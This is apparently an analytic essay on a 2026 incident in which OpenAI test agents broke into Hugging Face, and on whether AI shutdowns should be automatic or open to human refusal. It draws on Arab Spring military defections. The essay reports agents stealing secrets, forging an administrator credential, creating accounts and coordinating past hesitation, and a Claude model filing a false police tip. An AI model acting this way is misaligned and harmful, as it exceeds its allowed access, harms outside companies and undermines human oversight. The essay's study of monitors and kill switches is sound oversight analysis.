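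### From the alarm to the last copy

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and it found out only about a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and one agent solved its assigned exercise at 17:34. Agents also created an administrator account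 that responders didn't delete until the following day.

If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had applied, staff might have paused the runs by about 12:35, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert would have had to be serious enough to page someone, and it may not have looked serious. Nobody saw a connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company about them.

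By OpenAI's dates, all three alarms in June and July fell on a weekend, and the outage in early July began on a national holiday. Nothing in the company's account shows that thin staffing delayed anyone, though this would be easy to check. A plan that assumed a full team of experts was available would have been wrong each time.

Once OpenAI's staff understood what had happened, they acted quickly and broadly. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the family of models involved was off, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it.

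Even then, one copy was still running. It was a little-used checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which staff found and shut down on 29 July. The report that everything was off had been wrong for six days, though apparently no one had meant to mislead. Microsoft had a comparable accident in 2016 with its chatbot Tay, which it took offline 16 hours after release because Twitter users had taught it to post offensive messages. About a week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, as Second Thoughts recounts. Second Thoughts also points out that shutting down OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2023 would have involved perhaps dozens of separate systems, some of them at Microsoft, and that experimental copies might be missing from any list.

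Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone disobeyed an order to stop. Nobody gave one on 27 June, and on 7 July the people in charge allowed the tests to resume. The fines and prison terms in the two American bills would therefore have made little difference.

OpenAI emphasises better alarms as the remedy. The system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and the company calculates that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but a tool had already raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it found the message board. A second, more urgent alarm would have helped only if the people who responded had interpreted the evidence differently.

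Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Casar complains that they could not look at the use of message boards in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which leaves out both the first sighting and the final response. He also asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document. If those reports are true, part of the failure was a decision to do without warnings, which is harder to excuse than misreading a warning.

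### A false tip to the police

Anthropic took even longer to notice a much smaller incident. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, a few hours before OpenAI's Sunday morning alert, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

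Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip because it was marked as spam and never reached a detective.

The harm was slight, and a company would reasonably watch a dangerous hacking test more closely than a model filling in web forms, so the case is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would spot a serious attack. But it does show that an agent's action in the outside world can go unnoticed for 72 days at a second leading company. During that time, the engineers' willingness to stop the model made no difference, because nobody knew there was a reason to. Anthropic did know during the nine days between the discovery and the call to the police. It also briefed the White House and notified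 the other government agencies involved in similar cases, which may have taken up some of that time.

### The training pause

The best evidence against the pessimists is OpenAI's response to the incident. It immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research work that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, and remained so eight days later.

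OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring would use extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that outside experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at between $4 million and $15 million, and that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. By early September Anthropic had also announced a training pause.

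The pause is evidence against the essayist's claim that nobody in control would ever want to stop. The company's leaders held back their most valuable work even though they were racing well-funded rivals. Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios was more guarded. It noted that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted and that several senior safety staff had recently left the company.

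OpenAI had other reasons to pause besides the break-in. On 7 August it said that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the incident, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both endorsed a letter from experts calling on companies to pace their development. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. One of them, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested pausing "proactively" next time.

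The pause is limited evidence of how operators would act in a crisis. By August, nobody at OpenAI could doubt that its agents had attacked another company, and managers, safety staff and the public all agreed that something had gone wrong. An engineer in the middle of an emergency would have neither that certainty nor that agreement. Still, OpenAI's actions in June and August suggest that the losses from stopping were not its main obstacle. On 27 June, its staff let a single test run continue, although they could have ended it with almost no loss to the company. Once the company accepted that the danger was real, it gave up weeks of its most important training.

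## Whether to remove the human decision or protect the right to refuse

On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a genuine warning and let the test continue. One lesson is that software should have ended the run when the alarm went off, so that the outcome didn't depend on how staff interpreted the agents' message board. Other people draw almost the opposite lesson from human unreliability. They worry that the authoriser may order a stop by mistake or for a corrupt reason, and they want someone further down the chain of command to be able to refuse.

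A company or government could automate either the decision to shut down an AI or the steps that carry it out. In the first case, a monitoring system would stop the AI without waiting for a person to authorise it. OpenAI is working towards this, but such a system may misinterpret the evidence. In the second case, people would still give the orders but machinery would carry them out, so no subordinate could check their power by refusing.

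### The argument for automatic shutdown

OpenAI is building monitoring with graded responses, and its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It wants this mainly so that its safeguards can "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report supports this. On 26 June agents obtained an administrator's credential for the company's shared software service at 20:15 UTC, and by 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts. On 11 July they uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35. Three minutes later a Hugging Face server opened the file and disclosed its internal settings, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, live credentials were on the agents' message board. People could meet both of OpenAI's 30-minute targets and still pause the agents half an hour after such a theft was complete.

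Automatic shutdown also takes the decision during a crisis away from people who could lose share value or a bonus by stopping the system. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies' incentives would discourage them from using a kill switch even if one were easy to build. Those incentives remain under automation because someone still has to choose how alarming the evidence must be before the system stops. That person can decide calmly and in advance, which is a real improvement, but the same colleagues and customers will complain about each needless stop and ask for a higher threshold.

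OpenAI has already automated much of the investigation. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI investigator and a further automated investigation. Humans respond after these steps.

AI can make mistakes when analysing incidents, which is a good reason to keep the human decision for now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that AI analysis of the July incident was "often missing key details, wrong", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reconstructing a long incident is harder than spotting one suspicious action, so a monitor might do better. OpenAI reports that its monitors were very effective when run on records of the incident. But it had used hindsight to make this retrospective monitoring better at catching that kind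 of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

Even an accurate monitor could cause many false stops, because dangerous behaviour is rare. In a hypothetical example, a monitor watches a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless sessions, it stops about 100 harmless sessions a day along with the nine dangerous ones. These false stops would be a nuisance in a laboratory, much worse if the sessions were handling hospital admissions, and worse still if each alarm stopped the whole model.

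TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for companies that depend on a model the government might shut down, and TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider shutdown capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts that a mandatory switch would cause a disaster. The prediction is bold, but there is at least one plausible way it could happen. An attacker who learned what triggers an automatic shutdown could trigger it on purpose.

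Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a design that would remove the executor instead. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message every minute "from the authorities", which builds a default-to-stop rule into the hardware. Data-centre operators would have nothing to do, so a shutdown wouldn't depend on whether they were willing or reachable. However, if a single transmitter served every chip, its breakdown would be a common-cause failure that stopped them all, including the ones hospitals were using. Whoever ran the transmitter could also stop any company's AI by withholding the message.

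### The argument for a right to refuse

That last possibility worries people who want to keep a human executor. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare, warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. It cites a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. With that much support for a pause, an official's decision to shut down a system might be popular whether or not the system was dangerous.

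Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, had already described how such a power could be abused. He thinks the Commerce Department used a kind of letter in June that takes effect at once, without public comment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth, already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process. He does not conclude that the order was vindictive, and he reports the government's position that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. But an official with a grudge could have sent much the same letter, and an automatic executor could not have distinguished the two.

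*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more general version of the argument. Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader might replace people with AI systems loyal only to him, or the head of an AI project might build in a loyalty that nobody else could detect. A small group might also gain exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion and planning.

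The paper is mainly about AI that does things for a would-be dictator, but the power to shut AI down could also create one of the dangers it describes, exclusive access to advanced AI. If an official could shut down every model except the government's own, the government would be the only one with advanced AI, even if it had not built anything better. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, but that would give little protection if one person could shut down all but one supplier's models.

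The same reasoning can favour a shutdown that nobody can block. If the plotters were using the AI, everyone else would want it shut down at once, and an engineer loyal to the plotters could refuse. Leaving the decision to people protects against a coup only if most of those people oppose it.

A human executor might also notice a forgery. OpenAI found that on 13 July agents stole the key its software service used to sign credentials, forged an administrator's credential and had it accepted. An automated system that obeyed any correctly signed instruction could likewise accept a forged order to stop or restart, whereas a person might telephone to check. An AI agent in the executor's place would not necessarily be as careful. During the break-in, one agent had decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute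 deadline.

People who defend human judgement can cite well-known cases. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, which is an argument against automatic triggers. The manager of the Fukushima plant disobeyed an order in 2011 to stop pumping seawater into a damaged reactor, and his case is an argument against expecting operators to obey every order without question.

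### Obeying a wrongful order and refusing a rightful one

In this section, an order is wrongful if carrying it out would do more harm than good, and rightful if it would do more good than harm, whether it comes from a minister with full legal authority or a junior engineer with none. The two errors are obeying a wrongful order, which produces a false stop, and refusing a rightful one, which produces a missed stop.

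The right to refuse can't be limited to wrongful orders, because the engineer has to judge which orders are wrongful, perhaps in a few minutes and with poor information. A right that lets a brave engineer block an abuse also allows a necessary shutdown to be blocked by someone mistaken or self-interested.

Whether it is worth letting executors refuse orders depends on how often orders are wrongful and how much harm each kind of error does. Let w be the share of orders that are wrongful, A the harm from obeying a wrongful order and B the harm from refusing a rightful one. If executors always obey, the expected harm per order is w × A. If they may refuse, and they refuse a fraction r of wrongful orders and s of rightful ones, the expected harm is w × (1 − r) × A + (1 − w) × s × B.

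The numbers that follow are invented. Refusing a rightful order does $10 billion of harm. People who are allowed to refuse do so for 60 per cent of wrongful orders and 10 per cent of rightful ones, so they are fairly good at telling the two apart.

| Share of orders that are wrongful | Harm from obeying a wrongful order | Expected harm if everyone obeys | Expected harm if people may refuse | Better rule |
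|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $1 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.99 billion | Obey |
| 5 per cent | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.97 billion | Obey |
| 1 per cent | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1.39 billion | Obey |
| 5 per cent | $100 billion | $5 billion | $2.95 billion | Allow refusal |

Obedience is much better if a wrongful stop means a costly week without a chatbot. But if a wrongful stop could help someone take over a country, a right to refuse is worthwhile even when only one order in twenty is wrongful. The two camps may therefore disagree largely because they have different disasters in mind.

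The result also depends on how well people can tell wrongful orders from legitimate ones. If, in the last row, they refuse 10 per cent of all orders, wrongful or not, because they are frightened, confused or fond of the product, the expected harm rises to $5.45 billion, more than if everyone had obeyed.

### Pausing first and arguing afterwards

Several compromises are meant to allow a fast stop without giving the authoriser the final decision. One is to let software pause the system when minutes matter and have people decide whether to restart it once there is time to think. OpenAI's plan to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond is a step in this direction.

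An automatic stop would not have prevented the mistake of 7 July, when people allowed OpenAI's tests to resume too early. Frequent false alarms would make that mistake more likely. In the invented example of the monitor, 100 of each day's 109 stops are false, so an employee who restarted everything without checking would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Employees might soon stop checking. After a deliberate abuse of power, the official who gave the wrongful order may also control the restart, so someone independent would have to control it instead.

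A court could do so, but the AI Kill Switch Act would have companies obey first and contest the order later. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary then has up to five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The process could therefore take a week, and the department that issued the order would decide the request. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon, it waited nearly six months for the first of the two decisions.

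Much faster court review could make obedience the better rule even where wrongful orders are a serious danger. In the last row, if quick review cut the harm from obeying a wrongful order from $100 billion to $10 billion, the expected harm would be $0.5 billion under obedience and $1.15 billion with a right to refuse. This assumes that the harm builds up gradually and that the government would accept the ruling. A hearing a few days later would do little to deter an official who needed rivals' systems off for only one night or who meant to ignore the courts.

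Another compromise is to try narrow stops before broad ones. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights, which keeps a restart possible. A narrow stop does less damage if it turns out to be wrongful, which should make people more willing to carry out a rightful one.

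Companies need the technical means to stop only the users or activities they intend to stop. Because there was no nationality check, the June order about foreign users became what Rozenshtein calls "a global kill switch". OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by type of work, type of agent or individual task, which should help inside the company. But a stop can also be too narrow. OpenAI's repair of one service in early July kept the agents off the internet for only a couple of days, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator's knowledge might take several broad interventions at once. Each failed narrow attempt would give the agent more time.

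### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Supporters of automatic shutdown and defenders of a right to refuse could agree on every formula above and still choose different rules, because they would put different numbers into the formulas. The record of shutdown orders to AI companies is too short to estimate what share are wrongful. The June order was one case, and people still dispute whether it was justified.

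History may be more helpful about how people use a chance to refuse. If the orders that soldiers and police refused were mostly cruel or illegal, that would support leaving the people who carry out a shutdown some discretion. If they refused mainly when they expected the government to fall, or when the order threatened their own income, their refusals would be weak evidence of whether the order was wrongful. It also matters whether people refuse independently. One engineer's refusal might be a useful warning, but if it persuaded everyone else on the shift, a rightful order could fail completely.

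The case for automating the shutdown is stronger if capable operators regularly keep a harmful process running while they wait for certainty. Training, drills and clear rules would weaken that case if they could get the same people to stop in time, because a company could then have most of the speed of automation and still keep someone able to refuse.

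## Whether subordinates obey when authority is disputed: the Arab Spring

Between December 2010 and March 2011, mass protests broke out in Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen, Bahrain, Libya and Syria, and each country's ruler told his security forces to put them down. Generals and soldiers had to decide whether to use force against protesters who disputed the ruler's legitimacy. Two of the six armies abandoned their rulers, two defended them and two split.

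Political scientists have studied these uprisings closely because they offer an unusually good comparison. The protests were alike in size, grievances and peaceful beginnings, as Bou Nassif points out in *Endgames*, so the different results probably come from differences between the armies. Barany (2011) notes in *The Role of the Military* that all six rulers ordered their forces to suppress the protests, with lethal violence if necessary. He therefore rejects the suggestion, made by some commentators at the time, that the uprisings succeeded where the ruler was unwilling to order killing.

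Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, distinguish three responses to such an order. Loyal soldiers use force for the ruler. Soldiers who resist fight for the other side or stage a coup. Soldiers who "exit" stay in their barracks, go abroad, or turn up but hold their fire. Resistance is always defection, meaning open refusal or going over to the other side. Exit can be defection, as when a general announces it, or shirking, as when his troops take up their positions and then do very little.

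### Six armies in the same few months

| Country | What the ruler wanted | Who refused | Who obeyed | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Army support for the police; an order to fire is disputed | The army's chief of staff on most accounts, police units on another | Most of the police and the Presidential Guard, for several weeks | Fled on 14 January 2011 |
| Egypt | Suppression by force, with the army taking over from the police | The top generals, acting together | Police and hired thugs; some army units detained and abused protesters | Resigned on 11 February 2011 |
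| Yemen | Suppression by force | General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar and about a dozen other generals, with many of their troops | The Republican Guard and other elite units | Left office under a negotiated deal |
| Libya | Suppression with heavy weapons | Most units in the east, including their officers | Elite units led by the ruler's sons, and most top commanders | Lost power in August 2011, after months of NATO bombing |
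| Bahrain | Clearance of protest sites | Almost nobody | Nearly the whole army | Kept his throne |
| Syria | Suppression with tanks and other heavy weapons | Conscripts and junior officers, few at first and many later | The generals and the most trusted units | Stayed in power until December 2024 |

In Egypt the police collapsed before the army acted. On 28 January protesters overwhelmed them in Cairo and other cities, and by that night most officers had disappeared from the streets. Egyptians have disputed ever since whether the police fled or their commanders withdrew them. A shortage of staff is unlikely to explain the collapse, since Barany reports estimates that the police and security services employed up to 1.4 million people.

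Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army, and the generals went about two weeks without committing to either side. Some units detained protesters or let the police attack them, but according to Barany the troops never fired on the crowds. On 31 January a military spokesman promised on state television that the armed forces would not use force against the people. The generals took control on 10 February and persuaded Mubarak to resign the next day. They never passed down an order to shoot, so they didn't learn whether their troops would have obeyed one. Barany thinks many junior officers and conscripts would have refused.

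Yemen's army split after security forces killed 52 protesters on 18 March. Al-Ahmar, an old ally of President Ali Abdullah Saleh and a member of his tribe, defected to the opposition. One of the generals who joined him had recently lost his post for refusing to use force against peaceful demonstrators.

In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi tried to keep his army together with cash, threats and purges of commanders who hesitated. He also held unit commanders' families hostage. Soldiers who kept fighting the rebels later said their officers had told them they were going to fight foreign-inspired terrorists. Some of the soldiers who obeyed had therefore misunderstood the purpose of their orders.

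Silverman, in *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring*, gives the only figures for the Libyan defections. Rebel commanders estimated that 6,000 of the army's 50,000 troops had left by 21 February, about a week into the uprising, and 40,000 by 30 May. The rebels had good reason to exaggerate. The second estimate also came after two months of NATO air strikes, and many of those soldiers may have left to avoid being bombed.

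The two countries where the army stood by its ruler, Bahrain and Syria, were both divided by religion. Bahrain's king and nearly all his soldiers are Sunni Muslims, while most of the population is Shia. The government avoids conscription so as not to arm Shia citizens. In Syria, most generals, like the ruling Assad family, were Alawites, a minority of about 15 per cent. Most ordinary soldiers were Sunni, and at first the government relied on wholly Alawite units to do the shooting.

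### Whether anyone ordered Tunisia's army to fire

In the usual account of Tunisia, General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, refused an order from President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali and so forced him out of the country. Scholars disagree about what the order was. Barany writes that Ben Ali told Ammar to deploy troops to support the police, and that Ammar refused and soon placed his men between the police and the protesters. *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (Bellin 2012) says that Ben Ali ordered the army to shoot, as does Silverman.

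Amy Austin Holmes and Kevin Koehler reject this account entirely in Good Authority, a political science publication. They argue that the army largely followed orders throughout the uprising, including orders to use limited violence, and that the people who refused were in forces run by the Interior Ministry, in what they call a police mutiny.

The public evidence does not show whether General Ammar refused an order to shoot civilians. A video that spread on 13 January showed soldiers refusing to shoot at a crowd and apparently shielding it from the police. But soldiers who hold their fire may be disobeying an order to shoot, obeying an order not to, or acting without any order. A private conversation between a president and a general may leave no record, and the people involved have reasons to remember it in a way that flatters them. Ammar came out of the uprising as easily the most popular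 man in Tunisia, so he had little to gain by correcting the story that he had refused to kill civilians.

The lesson from Tunisia depends on which account is right. If Ammar refused, Tunisia shows that one senior officer can block an order he thinks wrong. If the police mutinied, the refusal came from the service that had been shooting protesters for weeks and that Ben Ali had favoured over the army for years. Theories that attribute the army's refusal to its poverty and professionalism would then be explaining a refusal that did not happen.

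Holmes and Koehler also dispute the usual account of Egypt. They argue that the army refused to defend Mubarak's rule but never joined his opponents. In their account, the generals removed him to save the rest of the regime and went on protecting him and his family. He felt safe enough to move to a villa in Sharm el-Sheikh, whereas Ben Ali left Tunisia.

### What an army stands to lose

Bellin argues that the armies generally had the means to crush the protests, and that the outcome depended on whether they were willing to. Every army wants to stay united and disciplined, keep its good name and protect its income. Shooting unarmed civilians threatens its unity, discipline and good name, especially when the crowd is large and peaceful and looks like the soldiers' own families.

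The commanders' dependence on the ruler can outweigh this reluctance. Generals in an army that promotes on merit can imagine keeping their careers under a new ruler. In what political scientists call a patrimonial army, the ruler appoints relatives, friends or members of his own sect, and they may expect to lose everything if he falls.

Bahrain fits this theory well, and so does Tunisia if the usual account is right. Egypt is harder to explain. Its army was professional, but it also ran businesses, from farming to housewares, that the regime protected. Bellin concedes that these facts pointed to opposite outcomes and that nobody could have been sure of the result, so the theory gives no clear answer for the largest of the six countries.

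A large crowd may discourage soldiers from firing, but crowd size is not a fully independent cause, because more people come out when soldiers seem unwilling to fire. Bellin herself says that the video of 13 January brought many more Tunisians onto the streets because it persuaded them that the army would not shoot.

Syria was a better test because Bellin was writing while the fighting there was still at an early stage. She predicted that if the uprising spread so far that Assad had to use his mostly Sunni regiments, many of their soldiers would desert, and many did. She also thought this would put the regime in mortal danger, but Assad stayed in power for about thirteen more years.

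Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, singles out two of ten factors that might affect whether troops defect. Troops are more likely to stay loyal if the regime gives them economic or political benefits, and also if they think it will survive. Even badly treated soldiers seldom defect from a ruler who looks likely to win. Soldiers judge his chances partly by what foreign governments do. Bahrain's soldiers were well paid, and in March 2011 they saw a thousand Saudi troops and five hundred police from the United Arab Emirates arrive to support the king.

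Egypt's generals had plenty of benefits too, including $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, but they still let Mubarak fall. Nepstad (2016) attributes this to the threat that Mubarak's son and expected heir, Gamal, posed to the army's business interests. Barany agrees that the generals despised Gamal. The explanation is plausible, but it changes the theory, which now depends on the income officers expect under the next ruler. If the army had defended Mubarak, its profitable businesses would have explained that equally well.

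With ten possible factors and only a few countries, it is also easy to find a match by luck. In the usual account of the four armies that did not split, those of Tunisia and Egypt refused and those of Bahrain and Syria obeyed. A meaningless yes-or-no factor, decided by a coin toss for each country, would predict all four correctly one time in sixteen. With ten such factors, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 48 per cent. Nepstad's factors are far from meaningless, and she offers her argument partly as a source of hypotheses for others to test. But six countries are too few to establish which of several sensible explanations is correct.

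If she is right about the second factor, the case for letting the people who carry out an AI shutdown refuse orders is weaker. Engineers who behaved like these soldiers would obey a wrongful order from a secure minister and resist a rightful one from a minister about to lose office.

### How rulers protected themselves from their own armies

In *Rethinking military behavior during the Arab Spring* (2016), Makara objects that theories like Bellin's do not fully explain how an army's degree of professionalism leads to loyalty or defection. In a 2013 article, he looked instead at coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to stop his own officers from overthrowing him. Arab rulers had good reason to take such measures. Silverman cites a count of 55 coup attempts in Arab countries between the Second World War and 1980, about half of them successful.

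To keep control of the army, a ruler can appoint relatives or co-religionists as commanders, buy officers' support, set up rival forces, spy on the army or encourage it to stay out of politics. Derek Lutterbeck surveyed these methods and concluded that family and religious ties bound armies to their rulers most strongly in 2011. The rulers of Egypt and Tunisia had used money and rival forces, but neither country's army suppressed the protests.

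Bou Nassif explains why the methods have different effects. Officers from the ruler's own group tend to be loyal whatever their rank, because they fear what the excluded groups would do to them. Money that goes only to the generals leaves junior officers resentful. Favouring the police makes officers of all ranks dislike them, and the army may then be slow to rescue them. Building up a rival force therefore makes a coup less likely, but it also gives the army less reason to help the ruler during mass protests.

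This account fits the six countries somewhat better than the other accounts do, because it can explain splits as well as unanimous decisions. Gaddafi and Saleh gave their sons the best units and neglected much of the regular army, and their armies split roughly between the favored units and the neglected ones. Al-Ahmar is an awkward exception because he belonged to Saleh's tribe, though he had lost influence and could see that Saleh's son was likely to inherit power.

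Neu (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from research on civil resistance campaigns in several regions. She finds that armies are more likely to defect when a dictator's methods of control have damaged their ability to do their job, and when the protests are large. She also distinguishes united defections, in which the leadership takes the whole army with it, from fractured ones, as in Bangladesh in 1990, when junior officers defected while their seniors stayed loyal.

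### Generals, conscripts and the person who pays them

Albrecht and Ohl treat an army as a chain of people with different interests, each of whom has some power over the person below, whereas most of these theories treat it as if it made one decision. They interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, and summarized their argument in The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*.

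A ruler facing an uprising first orders his top commanders to suppress it. They usually obey at the start, because they already have good positions and a revolt is a gamble. They then pass the order to subordinates, who have less to lose if the regime changes and who have to do the shooting and risk being shot. These subordinates may hate the order, but they are likely to carry it out if their commander can see what they do and punish them for refusing.

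In Bahrain, a small country, commanders could watch their soldiers closely, and almost everyone obeyed. In Syria, overlapping intelligence services kept desertions down in the spring of 2011. As the war went on, commanders lost some of that control, and many more low-ranking soldiers deserted.

The change over time in Syria is good evidence for this theory. The Sunni conscripts' religion did not change, so it alone cannot explain why many of them deserted later. But the opposition's growing control and the rising number of civilian deaths may also have affected them. Bahrain is weaker evidence because close supervision and a shared religion both predicted obedience there. The interviews are also limited, because people who recall a civil war years later may misremember their motives, and a deserter abroad can speak more freely than a soldier still serving.

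Al-Ahmar's men in Yemen are perhaps the most useful example for anyone designing a chain of command. They followed him into the opposition largely because he had a hold over them, particularly through the salaries he supplied. When he refused to obey the president, thousands of soldiers below him disobeyed the president too, but many of them did so by continuing to obey their immediate superiors.

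The same thing could happen in an AI company. If a minister ordered a shutdown and the head of engineering told staff to ignore the order, counting the engineers who kept the system running would not show how many had personally decided to refuse.

Silverman reaches a similar view by comparing Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria. He concludes that a regime's control over its soldiers often matters more than what the soldiers want.

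### Ten armies in the twenty-first century

The best-known wider comparison is *Staying Quartered* (2014), in which Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham looked for conditions that distinguish armies that disobeyed orders to repress mass protests from armies that obeyed. They began with seven armies that they judged to have disobeyed: Serbia's in 2000, Argentina's in 2001, Georgia's in 2003, Ukraine's in 2004, Ecuador's in 2005, Tunisia's in 2010 and Egypt's in 2011. They then looked for armies that had obeyed in similar circumstances and found three: Bolivia's in 2003, Iran's in 2009 and Bahrain's in 2011.

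In all ten countries the protests were mostly non-violent and very large, the police could not or did not stop them, and the head of state's survival was in doubt. The study leaves out Libya, where the opposition was armed, and Syria and Yemen, where the fighting was still developing. Pion-Berlin and colleagues used news reports, laws and scholarly work to judge whether each army met five conditions.

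| Condition | Seven armies that disobeyed | Three armies that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Thought policing protests an inappropriate task | 7 | 0 |
| Felt its duty was to the people more than to the government | 6 | 0 |
| Was dissatisfied with its pay, equipment or budget | 5, and 2 in part | 0 |
| Had no legal basis for the task | 4 | 0 |
| Had internal divisions that discouraged it from acting | 3 | 0 |

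The pattern is very clear, and some of the evidence is more convincing because it dates from well before the crisis. Argentina's army had had about 17 years of declining conditions, and a 1988 law barred it from internal security work, while Bolivia's army had put down protests many times.

Some popular explanations of why armies refuse to repress protests fit the cases poorly. Armies refused in democracies as well as dictatorships. Iran and Bolivia both used conscripts to repress protests, while Argentina's volunteers refused, even though conscripts are supposed to be reluctant to fire on people like themselves.

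Legal authority was not always enough to make an army obey. In Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador, the law allowed the president to use the army, and the army still refused. Anthropic, by contrast, complied in June 2026 once it had a legal order. Pion-Berlin and colleagues suggest that some of these armies may have bet that the president would fall and so never punish them. Anthropic had no reason to expect that the Commerce Department would soon be gone. People may be most likely to obey a legal order when they expect whoever gave it to still be there to enforce it.

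The clean pattern also depends on some doubtful judgements. To show that Egypt's army felt a duty to the people, the study quotes the high command's promise not to use force against them. That promise was also the army's public announcement that it would not repress the protests, so the supposed cause is partly the same as the result. According to the study, an army's allegiance was judged separately from whether it disobeyed, using statements and past practice. Egypt's constitution, which the study also cites, is better evidence because it was written long before the crisis.

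Tunisia is a bigger problem. If Holmes and Koehler are right that its army largely followed orders, that army belongs with those that obeyed, even though it met four of the five conditions for disobedience. None of those four conditions would then perfectly separate the armies that obeyed from those that disobeyed. The fifth condition, internal division, was present in only three of the ten armies.

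### Forty dictators in trouble

Aurel Croissant and colleagues at Heidelberg University looked for every "dictator's endgame" between 1946 and 2014, meaning a mainly non-violent mass protest in which an authoritarian ruler's survival depended on whether the military would disperse the crowds. They found 40, according to BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame*.

| What the military did | Episodes | Share |
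|---|---|---|
| Cracked down on the protests | 19 | 47.5 per cent |
| Shifted its loyalty, by staying in barracks or joining the opposition | 15 | 37.5 per cent |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 15 per cent |

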